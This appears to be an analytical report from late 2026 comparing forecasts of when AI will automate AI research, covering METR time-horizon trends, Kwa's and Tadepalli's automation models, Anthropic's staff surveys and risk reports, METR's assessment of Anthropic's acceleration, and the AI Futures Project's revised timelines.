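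Kwa and colleagues argue more abstractly that if an AI can complete every task that experts can, whatever its length, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic object that METR measures absolute success rates. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so an AI could be better than any expert at every length and still have a finite horizon. Even if the argument is right about the distant future, it does not show whether doubling times will shorten as horizons grow from a week to a year.

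The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this parameter could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

The effect is so large because the parameter applies again at every doubling. If the required horizon is twelve doublings away and each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 7.2 times the length of the first doubling. The total is 12 times that length if every doubling takes the same time, and 21 times if each takes 10% more time than the last. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, those totals are 26, 43 and 77 months. A slower path also extends into years when the AI Futures Project expects computing power to grow more slowly, which delays the coder further.

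METR's data help little in choosing the value, because trends that fit the past equally well can predict very different futures. The 3.6-month doubling time measured in November 2026 is mild evidence against a steady 10% reduction in doubling time, because METR's estimates for models since 2024 were already that short in January.

### Kwa's model without a time horizon

Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle that parameter. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves the horizon out. Instead, it relates the share of research tasks that AI has automated, *f*, to effective compute. This is the amount of computing power *C* multiplied by software efficiency *S*, so a company can raise it with more chips or with better algorithms. The relation is a logistic curve:

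f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further gains in effective compute automate the rest. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/*v*) times as much effective compute, so a higher 1/*v* means slower automation.

Automation then speeds up the research that improves the software:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

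S′ = R × S^(1−β)

*R* is research output, *L* is human labour, and S′ is the rate at which software efficiency grows. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI does 90% of the tasks, ten times as much human labour goes into each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research output rises with additional labour and computing power, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

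| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Automated share *f* in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α / (α + ζ), labour's part in research output | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Growth of *L* | Doubles every year until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Growth of *C* | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing |

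The median simulation with parameters drawn from these ranges passes 99% automation in 2032. Kwa calls several of his assumptions deliberately conservative: that the automated share never reaches 100%, that AI cannot make up for a shortage of human work on the remaining tasks, and that horizons do not grow faster than exponentially.

A simplified calculation shows why 99% takes so long. If *f* starts at one third, the odds that AI can do a given task are 1 to 2. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, or 198 times as high. With a 1/*v* of 2.8, effective compute must rise by a factor of 198^2.8, or about 2.7 million. At Kwa's starting rates, software and computing power together raise effective compute 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so reaching 99% takes a little under six years from January 2026. In the full model, software growth changes as automation increases, and the growth of computing power slows after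 2029.

The result depends heavily on 1/*v*. If 1/*v* is 1.5, the lowest value in Kwa's range, effective compute has to rise only about 2,800-fold, which takes about three years at the same rates. If it is 4.2, effective compute has to rise more than 4 billion-fold, which takes almost nine years. Kwa also found in a sensitivity analysis that 1/*v* and β delay automation most. Labour's part in research output matters less, because automation and the growth of computing power both raise research output quickly.

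Leaving out the horizon removes the parameter with the 21-year range, but *v* is hard to measure too. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses, based on other forecasting models and on asking around. He does not think he can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. To estimate *v*, he suggests repeated studies of how much AI speeds people up, lists of what AI automates each year, or a comparison of AI's time horizon with the guessed length of research tasks, corrected for real work. The last method would have the same uncertainty about long tasks and messiness.

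### Is there a single length?

Kwa's curve rises gradually, without a point at which AI research suddenly becomes automated. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October, reaches a similar result with the time horizon included. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon *h* and none that is longer. People's share of the work is then the share of working hours that belongs to longer tasks. He assumes that these hours follow a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum length:

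1 − f = s × (h / h0)^(−k)

Here *s* is people's share of the work when the horizon is *h0*, and *k* sets how quickly very long tasks become rare. Every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work. Tadepalli estimates a *k* of 1.31 from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that people had completed, which makes that fraction 60%. His range for *k*, from 0.52 to 1.87, gives fractions from 30% to 73%.

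Suppose that people still do half of the work when the horizon is forty hours. The horizon at which AI reaches a given share is then:

| Automated share | k = 1.87 | k = 1.31 | k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 hours | 140 hours | 880 hours |
| 99% | 320 hours | 790 hours | 74,000 hours |

The horizon required for 99% ranges from two working months to 37 working years. People who differ only on how much research time goes into very long tasks could therefore disagree as widely as Jurkovic and Lifland do.

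The true *k* for research is probably below 1.31, because METR's suite underrepresents long tasks, which are expensive to build and to time. AI companies may have better data. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and weighted each by staff time, but it has published only aggregate shares.

The two models also differ in how fast people's share of the work shrinks. Tadepalli's central figures imply about 92% a year, while Kwa's starting rates and a 1/*v* of 2.8 imply about 60% a year once AI does most of the work. Tadepalli's rate falls to 63% at the lowest *k* in his range, so a larger amount of very long work would explain nearly all of the difference.

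Gradual automation can still have sudden effects. On Kwa's assumptions, the human labour available for each remaining task rises to 2 times the original amount at 50% automation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. METR's criterion of a tenfold speed-up would correspond to about 90%, which AI reaches in the table at a horizon between 95 and 880 hours. That range is wide, but much narrower than the one for 99%. A threshold defined by an effect on research is therefore easier to express in hours than one defined by full automation, which depends on the longest tasks in the job.

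The effect on research also depends on how many agents a company can afford to run. Tadepalli distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and in 80% of his simulations research per unit of computing power was the tighter limit. Two companies whose models have the same horizon could therefore get very different amounts of research from them.

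In Tadepalli's curve, a task's difficulty for AI also depends only on its length, but some of a researcher's hardest decisions take minutes. If AI cannot make those decisions, no horizon length would be enough for a company that requires full automation.

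## Why developers and outside forecasters read the same trend differently

Between November 2025 and November 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks rose from about 5 hours to about 40. At the start of that period, Anthropic said its models could not do an entry-level researcher's job. By the end, it was telling investors that it might soon cross its threshold for accelerated research, while Google still reported no significant acceleration. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had expected automated coding between late 2027 and early 2030. The project now thinks AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's researchers during 2027.

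### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing what the model can do and what risks it poses. In the cards from 2025 and early 2026, the company judged that no model met the entry-level researcher threshold, but its automated tests were becoming too easy to support that judgement. *wunan's shortform* quotes a post saying that one card described all of the company's tests of research ability as close to saturation, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

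That made staff opinion more important. In the same card, heavy users of Anthropic's models reported that AI sped up their work by a median factor of 2 and a mean factor of more than 3, with a few very high answers pulling up the mean. The post's author suspected that the figures were inflated, but noted that, if accurate, they would put progress ahead of even the most aggressive forecasts. A commenter did not believe the figures, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

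Heavy users may also differ from their colleagues. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on running agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000.

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff survey gave a geometric mean productivity multiplier of 4. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compare this with 1.25 seven months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading of the figure, that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely and said that believing it would radically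 shorten its timelines.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also thought the survey was little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests and monitoring. METR's other objection, which proved important later in the year, was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

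Output figures avoid the problem of self-assessment but have their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021–2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) worked out what eight times the code would mean for research if each line were worth as much as before. In one standard economic model,

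research output ∝ code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 50% and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of all the new code is padding, so that useful code rises only fourfold, the factor is 2.

None of these figures is a rate of AI progress. In Cotra's simple model of research, with training compute supplying half of normal progress, a labour speed-up of *L* gives an overall pace of

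(1 + √L) / 2

times normal. The code count then implies a pace of 1.3 and the April survey a pace of 1.5, both well short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy. To reach a pace of 1.9, labour would have to run almost 8 times as fast.

### From "not yet" to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August, when the best models' horizons already exceeded the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company as saying that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, finds noticeably less conviction behind that rating than in February and notes that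 Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

In a private version that METR read, Anthropic expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

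In early November, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that describes a company to investors before it first sells shares to the public. Cotra quotes Anthropic as saying in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should lie well below the point of serious danger.

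### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its assessment of how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

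The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the analysis's assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

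The ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and make 1.9 an overestimate. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own series more than the pooled one.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is even less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

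METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Progress can therefore double while people remain essential. In February, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

Anthropic redacted some of the evidence in METR's assessment, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so the public figure of 1.9 is only part of METR's case for a doubling. Even with the full evidence, the METR team was not unanimous.

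### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, but this was not a determination under its Preparedness Framework, which has no level for a research intern. Days earlier, the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" under the framework, but that rating was for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every day its researchers work measures the agents' effort. But Kahn writes that the agents "produce more than three days of research output", which shows how easily a measure of AI use can be mistaken for a measure of AI's contribution.

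Google found in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end, which would put the company below the first research level in its framework. This is also compatible with METR's finding. If Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors, the ratio for all developers together should be lower than the ratio for Anthropic alone.

### How outside forecasters changed their dates

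After METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra began to doubt that the horizon would remain a useful measure. If long software projects are little more than bundles of shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because breaking a six-month project cleanly into shorter tasks might itself take two months.

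The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates three times in 2026. The table shows the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland gave for the automated coder, and their November judgement about a superhuman AI researcher. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Milestone and date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
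|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Not given | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder, April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Not given | Mid 2030 |
| Automated coder, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Only part of the April revision came from the trend. The AI Futures Project had shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. But Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, that change alone brings the date forward by about 6 months.

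By August, Lifland and colleagues had come to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding. They doubted that they could say which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. They were still very uncertain about timing. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

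Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment persuaded them to revise their timelines again. They estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland now expects a superhuman researcher at least two years before the date he gave in August for the automated coder, which is an easier milestone.

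The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when it is restricted to simulations in which AI contributes a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those simulations than in a typical one.

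This revision depends heavily on which of METR's ratios is right. If AI accounts for four fifths of the extra pace, a ratio of 1.9 implies an AI contribution of about 1.7, as the group estimates, while a ratio of 1.4 implies only 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so his forecast would be nearly right on the pooled data.

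Davidson separates two conclusions that readers of the assessment tend to run together. He now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner, because AI is better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up after that point without additional computing power. Davidson divides the necessary feedback loop into three steps:

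1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. He thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, even with the same computing power. This step looks somewhat stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still weaken it later.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI. He has raised his estimate of this step a little.

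Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on whether each gain in capability leads to a larger or a smaller one. Davidson thinks either is possible. Even if the gains shrink, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

Sceptics had questioned the acceleration before METR's assessment. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview's large gain may have come from a bigger model than usual, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. METR's data weaken this explanation, because training compute did not grow faster and newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. METR raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, and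 the public data are not enough to tell which is right. Neither of METR's points answers Naam's objection that benchmark progress overstates progress on real research tasks.

### Do they disagree about the milestone?

Much of the difference between OpenAI and the AI Futures Project comes from their use of different milestones. OpenAI says it has built an AI intern that works under human direction, which is compatible with the AI Futures Project's view because its milestone is a superhuman researcher that would not need a person to direct it.

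Anthropic and Cotra, by contrast, disagree about a single threshold. Anthropic says it may meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The details of the threshold leave some room for both views. Anthropic's July policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was a fifth higher than its average in that period, a ratio of 1.9 against METR's baseline would be 1.6 against the policy's. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

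### Private and public data

Someone who sees only public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. As Anthropic published more data, the estimated speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their minds within days of reading METR's conclusions, which is further evidence that access matters.

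People can disagree even when they have all the data, as Anthropic's researchers did over how much of the acceleration came from AI. Others reached the right conclusion without private data. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration, partly because people inside the companies kept saying it was happening, and he was surprised that METR's team had not expected it too. Secrecy therefore better explains why many outsiders noticed the acceleration late than why they still disagree about what it will lead to.

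### Ruling out a threshold and giving a best guess

A company that must show its models are safe and a forecaster who gives a median can report very different things from the same evidence. Suppose that METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around a ratio of 1.9 captures all the uncertainty, which is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. There is then about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds the threshold of 2. A forecaster would report 1.9, just below the threshold, but a company that had to be 90% sure of staying below 2 would have to act as if it had crossed the threshold.

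Anthropic's private August estimate was just below 2, and the true figure could plausibly have been above 2. When the company published "not yet by a factor of 2", it reported its best guess, but readers of that document needed to know what the company could rule out.

Anthropic's rules had also changed. Under its 2024 policy, the company used tests of a weaker ability to rule out the thresholds, so uncertainty counted against it. Cotra summarises the current condition as met once the company observes or expects doubled progress. A company that is unsure has not yet met this condition, so poor measurements can delay a finding that it has crossed the threshold.

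This difference does not explain Google's position, since Google claimed more than a lack of proof. It also does not apply between forecasters, who all give probabilities or medians.

### Staff judgement and trend lines

The AI Futures Project's August method shows how much a forecast can depend on whether one believes staff. The group assumes that the extra speed AI gives coders, *u* − 1, doubles every *D* months, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The time until an automated coder is

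months = D × log2((u_target − 1) / (u_now − 1))

Kokotajlo put the target at 20 and *D* at 5 months. The table keeps both and changes only the speed-up in August 2026:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's April survey | 13 | September 2027 |

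METR thinks its study's figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Even so, using a staff survey instead of a controlled study moves the date by at least 20 months.

Kokotajlo defends the surveys by arguing that they can show a trend even if every answer is too high. As *u* rises from 1.25 to 4, *u* − 1 grows twelvefold, which is more than three and a half doublings in seven months. If staff always overestimated *u* − 1 by a factor of three, the growth would be the same. But if the factor by which they overestimated it had tripled over that period, the real growth would be fourfold and the doubling time 3.5 months instead of 2. That is still fast, but large errors in the trend are possible when each survey asks a few dozen people at most and staff are newly enthusiastic about a model.

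By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Under the simple model of research, 12 times the labour would make research 2.2 times as fast overall, which is close to METR's estimate. Cotra finds it striking that the polls are close to her own rough figure of ten. The agreement mildly supports both figures, because hers starts from METR's benchmark estimate rather than staff reports, but neither is precise enough to confirm the other.

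Trend lines can also mislead when they pool data from sources growing at different rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total accelerated as Anthropic's share of it rose, which did not require either company to grow faster than before. Forecasts from pooled capability scores can go wrong in the same way.

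### Commercial and reputational interests

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR's findings appeared as Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A company gains from looking fast when it sells shares and from looking safe when it faces calls for regulation, so one can explain almost any statement by Anthropic as self-interest.

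The August report allows a better test, because Anthropic wrote two versions from the same data and only the private one included the doubt about exceeding a factor of 2. Different data, milestones or methods cannot explain that difference. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarm or to keep its indicators from competitors. It gave the second reason for its redactions in November, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. During the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

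On the other side, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to reveal. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted the company's own public wording from August.

METR has interests too. It took no payment for the assessment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic. It also depends on companies for access, and notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These pressures would mostly make METR gentler on Anthropic, so its criticism of the August report is more credible.

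The AI Futures Project's reputation is tied to *AI 2027*, and it would be vindicated if events in 2027 matched the scenario. But its record does not suggest that it bends its results to fit. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. The group now estimates that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, because research inside one company may speed up while benchmark and revenue figures lag behind.

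### Where developers were more cautious, and where less

For most of 2026, Anthropic estimated larger gains from AI than outside experts did. In the spring, its staff reported a fourfold speed-up. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely, and Greenblatt privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for research labour. In its September system card, Anthropic put the acceleration of progress at 1.5 times or more, above the top of Greenblatt's range for the year.

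The company was slower than outsiders to say what those gains meant for its thresholds. In August it said publicly that it was below a factor of 2, but METR later thought it might already have passed that threshold by July. The order reversed fully in November, when forecasters who had doubted the staff surveys began to predict full automation of research within about a year.

OpenAI's schedule is now also later than the outside forecasters'. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. The AI Futures Project expects a more capable system in 2027. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the core challenge is to automate research in a way that keeps people involved, and that he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety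 standards. If they do, such systems could arrive later than the outside forecasts even if the forecasters have judged AI's abilities correctly.
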